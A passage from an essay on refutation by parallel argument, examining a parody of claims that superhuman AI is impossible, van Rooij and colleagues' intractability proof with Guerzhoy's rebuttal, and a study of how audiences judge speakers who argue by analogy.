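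| Argument in the parody | Counterpart about intelligence | Is the parallel faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| We don't understand how a human body grows, so we can't build anything larger | We don't understand the brain, so we can't build anything more intelligent | It refutes the general claim that we can't surpass what we don't understand, but a defender can answer that we know other ways to make things large |
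| Height, weight and volume are different measures, so "larger than a human" is meaningless | People have many abilities, so "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless | Yes, though a skyscraper beats us on all the usual measures of size, and an AI might not beat us at everything |
| We evolved to fear large things, so the belief in supersized machines is false | People fear AI for psychological reasons, so the danger isn't real | Yes, because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, whatever the subject |
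| A machine and a human together are always larger than the machine | A human working with an AI will always do better than the AI alone | Yes, and the original is weaker, because adding a person always adds size but may not add skill |

The parody is less fair to people who think a machine could never truly have a mind. Its counterpart to their view is that a machine might be big but could never be "larger than life". Hardly anyone cares about that kind of largeness, whereas many people consider consciousness real and important. This difference matters to whether a machine could have experiences, but not to whether it could outperform us. The last of the seven arguments is pure mockery. It invokes quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, then omits the remaining steps as too technical. Without those steps, it can't match a real argument step by step, so it doesn't refute any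 particular one.

Garfinkel and colleagues explain in another footnote why they set out to prove that supersized machines are impossible, rather than only that nobody will build one soon. They say that many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept the weaker claim and think we should prepare anyway. The parody therefore doesn't apply to someone who only doubts that superhuman AI is close.

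### A proof that human-like AI is impossible

A mathematical proof should be the easiest kind of argument to test, because its general premises must be written down. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing required grows too fast for any realistic computer.

Gyges takes their core argument to be that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, too many for a learning system to do better than chance. Gyges objects that this would also rule out the autocorrect on a phone. Autocorrect also faces a great many possibilities, and it does better than chance because it doesn't check them all.

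This is a good answer to an argument from the count alone, but the theorem doesn't rest on the count. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out how it works (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with human-like abilities). Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a source of examples, D, each of which pairs a situation s with what a human did in it. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does better than chance:

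Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set suitable in situation s, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random choice is suitable. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any method that could achieve this margin could also solve a problem already known to be intractable, which is to tell whether some short program predicts a set of yes-or-no labels perfectly or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing.

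Guerzhoy points out that the proof assumes almost nothing about D except that a computer can quickly generate examples from it. If one replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same steps show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. But programs do learn to classify them. He allows for the remote possibility that the task is intractable in theory and that people managed it anyway, so he adds a case that leaves no doubt. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

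This charge is much stronger than the one about autocorrect. The proof covers any source of examples that meets its one condition, so nobody has to judge how closely pictures resemble human behaviour. Human behaviour is far more complicated than brightness, but no step of the proof depends on that difference.

Guerzhoy also identifies the flaw, which a parallel alone can't reveal. In the informal statement, D is a record of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be nearly anything. So the proof shows only that no practical method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A method that fails on some artificial source might still succeed on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure (people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess).

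A defender might argue that the brightness case differs in a way that matters, because people can carry out algorithms and a learner can't predict the results of some algorithms, such as ciphers, from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. People usually need pen and paper for long procedures, and the learning problem may become easier if the examples include their working. Nobody could learn to predict messages enciphered with a secret random key, but that isn't an interesting limit on human-like AI. He leaves open whether someone could repair the proof in another way, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible.

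### How audiences take it

A faithful parallel can still make the speaker look bad. Juthe cites a 1998 study by Bryan Whaley of how listeners judge people who rebut arguments with analogies. In one version, the speaker defends hunting the more plentiful whales and says that banning all whaling is like telling everybody to stop eating pork because one breed of pig is dying out. In the other, the speaker says only that the ban's supporters ignore the whales that aren't under threat. Listeners found the speaker who used the analogy less ethical and less competent. Juthe doesn't give the number of listeners or the size of the difference, and the ratings he reports are of the speaker, so they don't show which version was more persuasive about whaling.

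Juthe connects the effect with analogies that also attack the opponent, and advises against parallels that make the other person look stupid. He also says people tend to find comparisons within one subject more reasonable than comparisons between distant subjects, which is a reason to mention dog breeding before Gaunilo's island in a debate about AI. Listeners preferred the version of the whaling passage that just names the flaw, so a tester who knows where the flaw is could simply name it and leave the parallel out.
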